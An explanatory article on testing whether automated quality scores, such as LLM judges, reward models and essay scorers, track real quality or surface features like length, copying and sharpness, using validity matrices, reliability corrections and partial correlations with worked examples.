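# Testing whether an automated quality score tracks quality or surface features such as length and brightness

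## What does it mean for a score to measure quality and not something else?

An automated quality score is a number that a program or model gives a text, image or video to estimate how good people would judge it to be. Developers use these scores to compare and train systems when human judgement is too slow or too expensive. The usual evidence that a score works is its agreement with human judgements on a set of test examples.

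A score's agreement with human judgments can be misleading evidence that it measures quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study of language models as judges of chatbot answers, reported high agreement between those judges and people. The researchers also took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, padded each one by repeating the list, and asked the models to compare the padded answer with the original. All the models they tested sometimes preferred the padded version, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the rest. The same models correctly called a tie when they saw two identical answers.

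Both results can hold if the longer answers in a test set are usually better, and longer answers often do cover more of the question. A judge that rewards length will then agree with people on most pairs, and its bias will show only when someone lengthens an answer without improving it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that predictors given only surface form reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in the MT-Bench data. A judge that in effect counts words could therefore agree with people on much of that test, though this doesn't prove that the judges of 2023 did so.

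A *grader* is whatever produces the quality score, whether a formula, a trained model, or a language model instructed to judge. A *reward model* is a grader that developers train on human or AI preferences and then use to train another model or select its outputs. A *human rating* is the judgement of quality that researchers check a score against, and it has its own noise and biases. A *nuisance feature* is a measurable property, such as length or brightness, that should not change the score when judged quality stays the same.

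A score becomes a reward once it determines what a model outputs. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to one prompt, a grader scores them, and the user sees only the top-scoring answer. This leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses the grader's scores to repeatedly adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The preferences behind the score may come from people or from another language model. This choice matters because the two can favour length to different degrees. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did in the setting they tested.

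### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Psychologists faced this problem decades ago with tests of personality and intelligence. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a new test needs two kinds of evidence. *Convergent validity* is evidence that the test agrees with other measures of the same thing, preferably ones that work differently. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that it does not mainly track something it is not meant to measure. A test can therefore fail because it correlates too highly with a measure of something else. In their classic example, the subtests of a social intelligence test correlated less with one another than with subtests of general mental alertness.

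Campbell and Fiske also held that every test is a "trait-method unit", meaning that its scores vary partly with the trait and partly with the procedure used to measure it. In 1920, Edward Thorndike had found that ratings of a teacher's intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of the same teacher's voice. He thought this was absurdly high and attributed it to a halo, in which one rating influences the next. But a single high correlation could also mean that the two traits are actually related. To distinguish between these explanations, Campbell and Fiske asked for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and a table of all the correlations.

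Suppose people and an automated grader both rate 200 chatbot answers for quality and for verbosity. The table below shows invented results.

| | People: quality | People: verbosity | Grader: quality | Grader: verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People: quality** | (.64) | | | |
| **People: verbosity** | .25 | (.81) | | |
| **Grader: quality** | .54 | .50 | (.81) | |
| **Grader: verbosity** | .28 | .70 | .68 | (.81) |

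The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, meaning how well each measurement agrees with a repeat of itself. They should be high.

Human ratings and the grader's scores correlate at .54 for quality and .70 for verbosity. These cells compare the same trait measured by different methods, so they are the convergent evidence and should also be high. If a validation study includes only the grader's agreement with human ratings of quality, it gives the .54 and omits the rest of the table.

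The .50 and the .28 pair different traits and different methods, so they should be among the lowest numbers. But the grader's quality score correlates almost as strongly with people's verbosity ratings (.50) as with their quality ratings (.54). Campbell and Fiske thought it almost too obvious to say that agreement on a trait should exceed such values, but they showed that it often doesn't. In one set of personality ratings, people's ratings of their own assertiveness correlated .48 with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings of the same trait correlated less than that for both traits (.43 and .46).

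That leaves the cells where one method scores both traits: .25 for people and .68 for the grader. Ideally these lie below the agreement on each trait across methods, and for the grader's quality score the order is reversed. People find the longer answers slightly better. The grader gives quality and verbosity scores that rise and fall together, on the very same answers, so whatever real link exists between the two traits cannot by itself account for the difference. Campbell and Fiske read the influence of method off the drop from a same-method correlation to the correlation of the same two traits across methods, which here is from .68 to .50 or .28. (They had a further criterion, that the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, but it takes three traits to apply.)

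Real tables can look much worse. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. In some cases, benchmarks with a common design, such as the same score format, ranked models more similarly than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept did.

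A large correlation between traits scored by the same method doesn't prove that the method is distorting the scores. Well-organised essays tend to be grammatical, so a fair rater will often give both traits high marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore compared AI essay graders with trained human raters on residual halo, the correlation left between trait scores after fitting a rating model. Human ratings also contain method variance, and when both scored the same traits, the typical AI grader showed less residual halo than the human raters did. The AI median was .19 on one essay set, against .36 and .47 for the two human raters, and .37 on another, against .53 and .59.

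Discriminant evidence, which shows that a score does not measure something other than quality, is never complete because there is always another feature to check. Campbell and Fiske compared it to proving that some object does not exist. A researcher can show that a score has little overlap with length and formatting, but that does not reliably show whether it overlaps with confident tone.

### Reliability and the correction for attenuation

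The numbers in the table also depend on how noisy each measurement is. Classical test theory, which Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, carried over to the scoring of generated text, treats an observed score X as a true score T plus a random error E that averages out to zero over repeats. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

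Nobody observes T, so researchers estimate the ratio. They run a grader twice on the same outputs and correlate the results, or they split the human raters in half and check how well the two groups' scores agree.

Random error pulls a correlation towards zero. Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904, as Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, recounts, and Spearman (1910) defended it on the ground that a correlation should depend on the things themselves and not on how efficiently somebody happened to measure them. The formula divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

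$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

This gives .54 / √(.64 × .81) = .54 / .72 = .75 for quality in the invented table. The denominator, .72, is the correlation we would expect with measurements this noisy even if the grader's true scores matched people's perfectly, so .54 is better than it seems. The correlation between the grader's quality score and people's verbosity ratings rises from .50 to .50 / .81 = .62. The gap between the two correlations grows from .04 to .13 because people were less consistent about quality than about verbosity. The grader looks better after the correction, but its .62 correlation with verbosity is still a concern.

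Noise in the human ratings can severely limit how well any score correlates with them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) audits language models that rate AI's bearing on different occupations. It splits the human raters into random halves, and the halves' averages for each occupation correlate at a median of .049, which implies a reliability of about .093 for the full group. Under the usual assumptions, the expected correlation between any grader and the full group's averages is then at most √.093, or roughly .30. The paper treats this limit as rough context because the estimate is uncertain and mixes disagreement among raters with differences among the tasks within an occupation.

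The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gives an example in which noise shared within one run biases the estimate, and no reliability can correct that bias. A grader that scores quality and verbosity in a single pass could easily have this problem, so correcting the .68 in the table requires separate runs. The division also inflates the result when an estimated reliability is close to zero. In one of that paper's image-classification experiments, the "corrected" correlation was above 1 in 70 of 100 classes.

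A reliability figure also depends on the outputs being graded as much as on the grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was .5223 for the model's verdicts and .5231 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations with the error rate fixed at the model's measured 4.72%, the same coefficient ranged from .01 to .68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. A reliability figure from one test set is therefore a poor input to a correction on another.

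### Construct-irrelevant variance

A word counter has a reliability of 1, though it measures only length. If a grader adds the same bonus for length every time it runs, the bonus counts as true score in the arithmetic above, and the correction for attenuation doesn't remove it. When human raters also favor length, their correlation with the grader is already inflated, and correcting for noise raises it further.

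Messick calls this kind of error *construct-irrelevant variance* in his 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. The construct is what a test is supposed to measure, and the irrelevant variance is "excess reliable variance" that comes from other constructs or from the method. He describes two forms. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a test of subject knowledge demands too much reading. Irrelevant easiness raises them, as when clues in the format let somebody answer correctly without the ability being tested. A grader that rewards length makes both errors, because it scores padded answers too high and terse correct ones too low. Messick adds that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. Length is a good example, because some questions need a long answer.

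Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this vocabulary into machine learning. They discuss models that American health systems used to find the patients who most needed extra care. The models predicted the cost of care and used it as a measure of need. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. One such model selected a group of patients that was only 18% Black. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement with a measure nobody has validated can give "a false sense of security". This warning applies to a new grader when the main evidence for it is agreement with an older grader. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) has since applied their framework to language models as judges.

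### Predicting, changing and optimising

Suspicion of a nuisance feature can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

One question is whether the feature predicts the score. Answering it requires only a set of scored outputs and a way to measure the feature. Researchers can check how well length alone predicts the score, or compute a partial correlation, which is the correlation between score and human rating that remains after removing the part of each that length predicts linearly. But a feature can predict the score without influencing it. For example, longer answers may score higher because they contain more correct information.

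Experiments can test whether changing a feature changes the score. A *controlled perturbation* edits one feature and is meant to leave the rest unchanged, and the two resulting versions form a *counterfactual pair*. The padded lists of 2023 were such an edit, and graders still differ in how they respond to padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some favour it while others mark it down. A stable verdict isn't enough, because a grader that gave everything the same verdict would also pass this test. Chen and colleagues therefore measure both *invariance*, how often a verdict stays the same under edits that don't affect quality, and *sensitivity*, how often it changes under edits that do. They tested seven AI judges on scientific claims, with thresholds set so that invariance was at least .90. The judges kept their verdict under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9%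 of the edits that altered how far a claim went beyond its evidence.

Optimising a score can inflate a surface feature even when the score correlates strongly with quality. Suppose that quality and length vary independently among a model's answers to one prompt, that both follow a bell curve, and that the score equals quality plus half of length, with each measured in standard deviations. That score correlates .89 with quality. If the model writes 16 answers and we keep the one with the highest score, that answer will on average be 1.58 standard deviations better than the model's typical answer, but also 0.79 standard deviations longer.

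Best-of-16 sampling can choose only among answers the model would have written anyway, but reinforcement learning can shift the model towards answers longer than any on which the grader was compared with people. The outputs used to check a score before use are its *audit distribution*, and the outputs a model produces after optimisation against the score are the *policy-induced distribution*. A correlation measured on the audit distribution describes how the grader behaves on those outputs. Training can move the model's outputs far from them, where the correlation may not hold.

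## Does a trivial feature predict human ratings as well as the score does?

An ordinary validation study already has a score and a human rating for every output. To test whether the score tracks a surface feature, a researcher can also measure that feature for each output, such as word count for an essay, word overlap with the source for a summary, or sharpness for an image. The researcher then calculates the correlations between the score, the human rating and the feature. If the feature correlates with the human ratings about as well as the score does, the score's correlation with those ratings isn't enough to show that it measures anything beyond the feature.

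### Word count in essay scoring

Automated essay scoring had this problem early. In 1966 Ellis Page published a system that graded 276 high school essays from 32 measurable features. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) reports the system's multiple correlation with human scores as .65, high enough to suggest that machines would soon mark essays.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, later built a system called e-rater. In 2006 two ETS researchers, Attali and Burstein, wrote that a system that scored essays by length alone was clearly not valid, though they acknowledged that it could agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other.

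Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, used this admission to criticise e-rater itself. The system scored organisation by counting "discourse elements", usually paragraphs, and development by the average number of words in each. Multiplying the two gives roughly the number of words in the essay. Perelman cites a 2008 study by Attali and Powers, also of ETS, that found both measures so closely related to word count that word count could replace them.

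According to Perelman, the developers replied that human graders are unreliable and sometimes capricious, so a machine that applies explicit measures to every essay can have better construct validity than they do. The developers admitted that e-rater's coverage of writing ability still needed work. Their reply has some merit as a criticism of human grading, but grading consistently doesn't resolve the complaint about length.

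Perelman attributed much of the correlation between length and score to the timed exam. He combined College Board reports, an independent study and his own data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and found that length accounted for 40–60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes to write (a correlation of .63 to .77). It accounted for about 20% when they had an hour (about .45) and 10% or less when they had 72 hours (.32 at most). For untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it accounted for 1.7% (.13). He argues that students who must write at once on a topic they have barely considered can show little except how much they can write, and that both people and machines give higher scores to longer essays.

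The studies he compared differed in their students, topics and graders as well as in the time allowed. A word limit also makes essays more alike in length, which lowers the correlation whatever the graders value. Still, the correlations range from .13 to .77, so a word-count baseline from one kind of writing can't be assumed to hold for another.

The comparison also needs the same human benchmark throughout. In 2012 Shermis and Hamner reported that nine vendors' systems scored student writing about as accurately as people did. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objected that the study compared human graders with each other but compared the machines with a "resolved" score. In four of the eight sets of essays, the resolved score was the higher of the two human scores. A system could therefore improve its result by rounding up borderline scores, an advantage that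 human graders who didn't know the rule lacked. A word-count baseline would have the same unfair advantage if researchers fitted it to the resolved score and then compared it with the agreement between two people.

### What the three correlations can suggest

| Score and people | Feature and people | Score and feature | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The score picks up something people value that this feature misses. It may still follow some other feature. |
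| High | About as high | High | The test set cannot separate the score from the feature. |
| High | About as high | Low | The score and the feature match people for different reasons, and combining them should predict the ratings better than either does alone. |
| Low | Low | High | The score follows something that people do not reward on this test set. |

None of these patterns proves that a grader relies on the feature. Summaries that copy long passages from the source article contain few errors, so a grader that checks every claim against the article will favour them without measuring copying. A partial correlation can't rule out this explanation, because it is calculated from the same three correlations.

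Noise in the human ratings lowers any correlation with those ratings but not the correlation between the automated score and length. A good score can therefore correlate more strongly with length than with the ratings.

A grader's scores can depend on a feature even when their correlation with it is low. For example, if scores rise with length up to 300 words and fall after that, the two effects can cancel and leave a correlation near zero.

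### Copying and the faithfulness of summaries

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, applied the check to automated graders of news summaries. The graders were meant to score faithfulness, which is whether the article supports what the summary says, without comparing the summary to a human-written one. One grader, FactCC, is a neural network trained on artificial examples made by altering sentences from articles. Another, DAE, was trained on human annotations of errors and checks whether the article supports the grammatical links between words in the summary.

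The trivial feature was *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. Copied text is usually faithful, but density can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. The researchers also tried *coverage*, the percentage of the summary's words that appear in the article.

Across summaries from 16 systems, FactCC scores correlated .36 with existing human ratings and .59 with density. For DAE, the correlations were .38 and .76. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC did.

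Both graders correlated more strongly with density than with human ratings. By a rough estimate using the correction for attenuation, noise in the ratings could explain the whole gap only if their reliability were below about .37 for FactCC and .25 for DAE. Even if noise isn't the explanation, the graders might be detecting real errors that happen to be rarer in copied text.

Durmus and colleagues define a spurious correlation in a way that requires two test sets. The grader's scores must agree with human ratings on the usual set. On a second, carefully constructed set, the scores must no longer agree with human ratings but still track the feature. The paper gives the example of a test that mixes professional writing with ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would do very well on it, but that would be little evidence of how well it judges two grammatical answers.

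So they also tested how well each grader ranked the summarisation systems, by checking for every pair whether the system the grader scored higher also had the higher human rating. They repeated this with only the systems that had faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5 and density below 30. The table gives the share of pairs that each measure ranked correctly, including two graders that the researchers trained themselves.

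| | All pairs of systems | Pairs within the low-density, faithful group |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC retrained on a newer network | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same network, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

The full set of 16 systems included some that mostly rewrote the article and some that copied heavily from it, such as Lead-3, which just takes the first three sentences. The heavy copiers made fewer errors, so a grader that measured only copying could rank many pairs of systems correctly. Systems in the smaller group barely differ in density, so a grader needs other evidence of which is more faithful. FactCC, DAE and density all did worse than chance on that group.

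This makes the smaller group the more informative comparison. It is also the comparison developers care about, because the smaller group included the best summarisation systems of the time, and a grader's ability to spot Lead-3 doesn't help a developer choose between two of those systems.

The drop alone doesn't show that the graders were measuring density. Ranking the systems in this group is harder for any grader because there are fewer pairs and the human ratings are close together, so noise can more easily put two systems in the wrong order. The researchers also didn't report how closely FactCC and DAE followed density within the group, which their own definition requires.

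The last two graders in the table provide better evidence. Durmus and colleagues trained a network to predict faithfulness and added a second output, trained to predict density from the same internal representation. They reversed the training signal from the second output, which pushed the network towards representations that contain little information about density. The correlation between the network's scores and density fell to .28, and it ranked 59.2% of pairs correctly in the smaller group. The same network trained on the same data without the density output ranked 27.7% correctly. The human rankings in that group were therefore not pure noise, and removing information about density helped the grader recover them. But 59.2% is still weak for choosing between two systems.

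Their results for chatbot replies are more mixed. The trivial features were length and *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. Neither depends on what the other speaker said. On one of three datasets, TopicalChat, a simple combination of the two matched human ratings significantly better than all three learned graders. On another, PersonaChat, the combination did almost as well as the best grader, USL-H, whose scores correlated .50 with human ratings and .51 with length.

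However, USL-H's correlation with length was .51 on PersonaChat, .36 on TopicalChat and −.21 on the third dataset, DailyDialog. If the grader gives a fixed bonus for length, something else in the DailyDialog replies must have outweighed it. Part of the correlation must come from which replies are in the dataset, so a researcher who had only the PersonaChat figures could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the grader.

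### Test sets that surface form can solve

The same check can show how much a test set can reveal about any grader. In their August 2026 preprint, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on public datasets that researchers use to validate reward models and AI judges. None of the predictors could process an answer's meaning. One used only the word count. Another used ten numbers, including counts of punctuation and line breaks and the rates of digits, capital letters, hedges such as "may" and universal words such as "always". The last used short character sequences, which carry some trace of vocabulary as well as style.

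Each predictor was a logistic regression, a standard method that weights features to predict a category. Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts, fitted the predictor on four and tested it on the fifth. Where the data allowed, they kept related items in the same part so that the predictor couldn't rely on recognising a topic. They didn't tune the predictors. When they refitted them on shuffled labels as a check, performance fell to about chance, as expected. They then selected the best predictor for each dataset.

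In the paired test, the predictor had to pick which of two answers to the same prompt was labeled better in the dataset. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Dataset | Pairs | Correct from surface form |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% |

The preprint describes this as 55–67% across five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers, not pairs. There, the best predictor's chance-corrected agreement with the labels was only .07.

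Chen and colleagues also argue that surface cues are much easier to exploit in pairs than in single answers. For MT-Bench, they contrast .30 on single answers with 67.4% on pairs, but only the .30 is corrected for chance agreement. With the same correction, the paired figure is .35, a modest increase. On RewardBench, the corrected figure falls from .30 on single answers to .25 on pairs.

RewardBench's attempt to control for length also went wrong. According to the preprint, the benchmark required preferred answers to be no longer than the rejected ones, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by favouring length. In the released data the preferred answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer is correct 59.7% of the time. The best fitted predictor does only 2.7 points better than this rule. A reward model that favours short answers therefore scores higher than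 it would on a balanced set, and one that favours long answers scores lower.

RM-Bench was the hardest of the four for the predictors. Its designers wrote the answers in three levels of style and crossed them, so the better answer is sometimes the plainer one and sometimes the more elaborate. At the other extreme is a preference dataset that several of the preprint's authors had built, where the label records the role an answer had in the process that generated it. Surface form was enough to get 99.6% of those pairs right, so agreement with such labels is almost no evidence of whether a grader understands the text.

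These predictors had an advantage over most graders because they were trained on labels from the dataset they were tested on. A grader without access to those labels can exploit a surface cue only if it already favors the cue in the same direction as the labels. The cues also differ between datasets. Only two of the 20 transfers from one dataset to another could be tested, because the others involved incompatible labels, and the corrected agreement in those two was .16 and .11. On MT-Bench, the voters may also have liked longer answers, which Chen and colleagues say they can't distinguish from a flaw in the dataset.

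They recommend comparing the best surface predictor with the human ceiling, which is how well people agree with the labels under the same conditions. Suppose people match 80% of the labels in a dataset and the best surface predictor matches 67%. A grader that matches 75% then closes 8 points of the 13-point gap. If the surface predictor matched 79%, the same grader would do worse than the surface predictor.

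### Sharpness and general image quality

Images allow the same comparison. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *VisionQ*, tested 21 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on figures from computer vision papers. Each of the 309 questions showed two to four outputs from competing methods and asked which was best on a named criterion, such as how well the output preserved an object's shape. Because the number of options varied, random guessing would get 32.2% of the questions right on average.

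The sharpness baseline used a standard edge filter to pick the image with the strongest variation between neighbouring pixels. The researchers also tried three existing models that predict the general quality of a single photograph.

| | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 36.2% | 30–43% |
| MUSIQ, image-quality model | 40.1% | 34–46% |
| TOPIQ, image-quality model | 40.8% | 34–47% |
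| CLIP-IQA+, image-quality model | 41.7% | 35–49% |
| Grok-4.20, weakest judge | 39.8% | 35–45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, strongest judge | 68.6% | 62–74% |

The data don't show that sharpness predicts human ratings better than guessing, so sharpness can't explain the success of the better judges. The weakest judge did no better than the image-quality models, which were not given the question.

The answer key records which output the paper's authors claimed was best, rather than human ratings. Their pick was always their own method or a variant of it. To see whether others agreed, Vu and colleagues gave part of the test to two people who didn't know which method was which. On the 88 questions that both were willing to decide, they chose the authors' pick 62.5% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 32.7% for guessing. The key therefore reflects something that independent readers can often see, though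 a judge could also match it by favoring polished images in general.

The researchers tested for this by replacing the criterion with "Which output is better overall?". Six judges kept 86–97% of their accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 70.9% in a fresh run of the original test to 63.8%, so naming the criterion added only 7 points, while Gemini beat the best image-quality model by 27 points. For a judge that is supposed to apply a named criterion, its own answers without the criterion are much harder to beat than sharpness or an image-quality model.

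## What does a partial correlation show, and when does it mislead?

Even when length predicts human ratings about as well as a score does, the score may still contain information about those ratings that length doesn't. Ideally, a researcher would check whether people prefer the higher-scoring answers among those of exactly the same length, but most test sets have too few such answers. A partial correlation approximates that comparison using answers of every length.

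### Calculating it from residuals

Let S be the score, H the human rating and L the length, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best straight-line prediction of S from L is then L multiplied by their correlation. The *residual* is what remains after subtracting the prediction:

$$e_S = S - r_{SL}L \qquad e_H = H - r_{HL}L$$

An answer with a positive e_S scored higher than usual for its length. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two residuals. Their covariance works out as r_SH − r_SL r_HL, and their variances are 1 − r_SL² and 1 − r_HL², so three plain correlations are enough to calculate it:

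$$r_{SH\cdot L} = \frac{r_{SH} - r_{SL}\,r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SL}^2)(1-r_{HL}^2)}}$$

The product in the numerator is the correlation we would expect between score and rating if length were their only link. Suppose the score correlates .50 with human ratings and .70 with length, and human ratings correlate .60 with length. Length alone would then produce a correlation of .70 × .60 = .42, which is most of the .50:

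$$r_{SH\cdot L} = \frac{.50 - .42}{\sqrt{.51 \times .64}} = .14$$

This is the *surviving agreement* between the score and people once length is taken out. The same three correlations also give the *excess dependence* of the score on length, meaning how far the score follows length beyond what the human ratings would predict. The calculation is the same with H and L swapped:

$$r_{SL\cdot H} = \frac{.70 - .50 \times .60}{\sqrt{.75 \times .64}} = .58$$

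A *semipartial correlation* removes the third variable from only one of the two variables being correlated. Its square is the extra share of variance explained by adding a predictor. Length alone explains 36% of the variance in these human ratings, and adding the score raises this to 37.3%. When the score is the variable being predicted, human ratings alone explain 25% of its variance, and adding length raises this to 50%.

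A score can do very well on surviving agreement and badly on excess dependence, so high surviving agreement doesn't make a score safe to optimise. The earlier best-of-16 example used a score equal to quality plus half of length, with quality and length unrelated. If human ratings measured quality perfectly, that score would have a surviving agreement of 1, because anyone who knows an answer's length can work out its quality from the score. Its excess dependence would also be 1.

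A partial correlation can be higher than the original correlation. If a score correlates .40 with human ratings and .50 with length, but people slightly prefer short answers (−.30), the partial correlation controlling for length is .67. The score's length bias was hiding how fairly well it tracks human ratings otherwise, and correcting for length helps most in cases like this.

### Noisy ratings make a perfect score look biased

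Excess dependence has a serious flaw in that it can be large even for a score with no bias. Suppose a grader's score equals true quality on every answer. Longer answers tend to be somewhat better, so length and quality correlate at .50. The human ratings contain random error, with a reliability of .60.

The score correlates .50 with length because quality does. It correlates √.60 = .77 with the human ratings, and the ratings correlate .50 × .77 = .39 with length. Excess dependence is then

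$$r_{SL\cdot H} = \frac{.50 - .77 \times .39}{\sqrt{.40 \times .85}} = .34$$

The grader gives no bonus for length. But the ratings measure quality with error, so answers with the same rating still differ in quality. The longer ones are better on average, so the perfect score is higher for them. Using four times as many raters would raise the reliability of the ratings to about .86, but the excess dependence would still be .21.

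Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed how general this problem is. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −.02, as it should. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .40, a correlation of .33 remained. They found a spurious relationship in 92% of 10,000 runs of the simulation.

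A bigger sample makes the mistake more likely, because it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. A test at the usual 5% level should find a nonexistent effect 5% of the time. In one of their scenarios, with 30,000 cases, modest correlations of .2 and a respectable reliability of .8, the rate was 25%, and it rose to 76% when reliability was .4. Audits of graders can easily include thousands of answers, so a tiny p-value for excess dependence is weak evidence of bias.

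Surviving agreement is more robust when the feature is word count, because a program can count words without error. Noise in the human ratings then only pulls the result towards zero. For the perfect score above, surviving agreement is .73 instead of 1. The problem returns if word count stands in for something harder to measure, such as padding, because controlling for a rough proxy removes only part of padding's effect.

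### Modelling the error

Westfall and Yarkoni propose including measurement error in the analysis. A *structural equation model* treats true quality as an unobserved variable, and each rater's mark as that quality plus error. It then estimates how the score and length relate to the unobserved quality. With several raters per answer, the researcher can estimate reliability from the data. With only one rating per answer, the researcher has to assume a reliability, so Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of values to see whether the conclusion changes.

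One example uses two personality questionnaires that both measure agreeableness. Each predicted illegal drug use after controlling for the other, but only if both had a reliability of at least .92. Their estimated reliabilities were .73 and .79, so there was no good evidence that the two measured different things.

With just a score, a rating and a length, the correction fits in one formula, where α is the reliability of the human ratings:

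$$r_{SL\cdot Q} = \frac{\alpha\, r_{SL} - r_{SH}\,r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(\alpha - r_{SH}^2)(\alpha - r_{HL}^2)}}$$

Q is true quality. For the perfect score the numerator is .60 × .50 − .30 = 0, so the false alarm disappears. (The denominator is also 0, because a perfect score leaves no residual once true quality is known.) Applied to the first example, where excess dependence was .58, the formula gives:

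| Assumed reliability of the human ratings | Excess dependence on length |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | .58 |
| .80 | .53 |
| .60 | .41 |
| .50 | .27 |
| .43 | .00 |

If the ratings have a reliability of .80, the evidence against this grader is fairly strong, but if their reliability is .43, there is no evidence against it. Readers can't tell which case applies when an audit reports excess dependence without the reliability of the ratings.

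The correction also needs more data. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with strong confounding, an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of .3 required about 80 cases when the control variable was perfectly reliable, about 180 when its reliability was .8, and about 1,200 when it was .4. The correction also handles only random error. If all the raters favour long answers, excess dependence on length shows only whether the grader favours length more than the raters do.

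Developers can make the same mistake when they compare graders. Two noisy measures of exactly the same thing will often each predict human ratings even after controlling for the other. Westfall and Yarkoni found that this happened more than 65% of the time with reliabilities of .8, a true correlation of .5 with the outcome and 300 cases. So this result doesn't show that a new grader and an old one each capture something the other misses. Showing that the new grader is better requires a direct test of the difference between their coefficients, even if the new grader's coefficient is significant and the old one's isn't.

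### Curves, prompts and narrow ranges

A variable can still bias a result after researchers have "controlled for" it, even when every measurement is exact. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* criticises the common inference that controlling for a variable removes its bias.

The residuals above come from straight-line fits, so a partial correlation can miss a curved relationship, just as a plain correlation can. Suppose people and a grader both prefer images of medium brightness and mark down dark and bright ones equally. Neither the ratings nor the scores then have any linear correlation with brightness, so the partial correlation equals the original correlation. A reader could conclude that none of the agreement comes from brightness, when all of it might.

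Replacing the values with ranks helps if the relationship bends but always goes in the same direction, as when each extra hundred words adds less than the last. It doesn't help with the brightness example, where the relationship reverses. For that, a researcher can divide the images into narrow bands of brightness and calculate the correlation between score and rating within each band. A stricter method is to take pairs of answers to the same prompt that are nearly equal in length and count how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. This requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship, but it discards most of the data, and the pairs that remain may be unusual.

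Mixing different prompts can reverse a correlation. Suppose three answers to a factual question contain 40, 50 and 60 words and score 8, 8.5 and 9. Three answers to a request for a travel plan contain 400, 500 and 600 words and score 5, 6 and 7. Within each prompt, the correlation between length and score is 1. Across all six answers it is −.75, because the travel plans are longer and score lower. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, ratings and lengths before calculating any correlations removes the differences between prompts. Comparing answers within each prompt is right for a score that will be used in best-of-n selection, which chooses only among answers to the same prompt.

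A test set with little variation in length can make a grader's length bias look small. If the answers in the first example varied only a quarter as much in length, and nothing else about the relationships changed, the score's correlation with length would fall from .70 to .24 and its excess dependence from .58 to .21. The grader would still add the same number of points for every extra hundred words. That slope and the range of lengths in the test set are therefore worth reporting alongside the correlation.

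*Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* warns that controlling for a variable just because it correlates with the effect of interest can introduce bias. For example, users might copy a chatbot's answer because it is correct or because it is short. The long answers they copy will then tend to be correct, since no one copied them for being short. Controlling for copying would therefore create a correlation between length and correctness, even if the two are unrelated across all answers.

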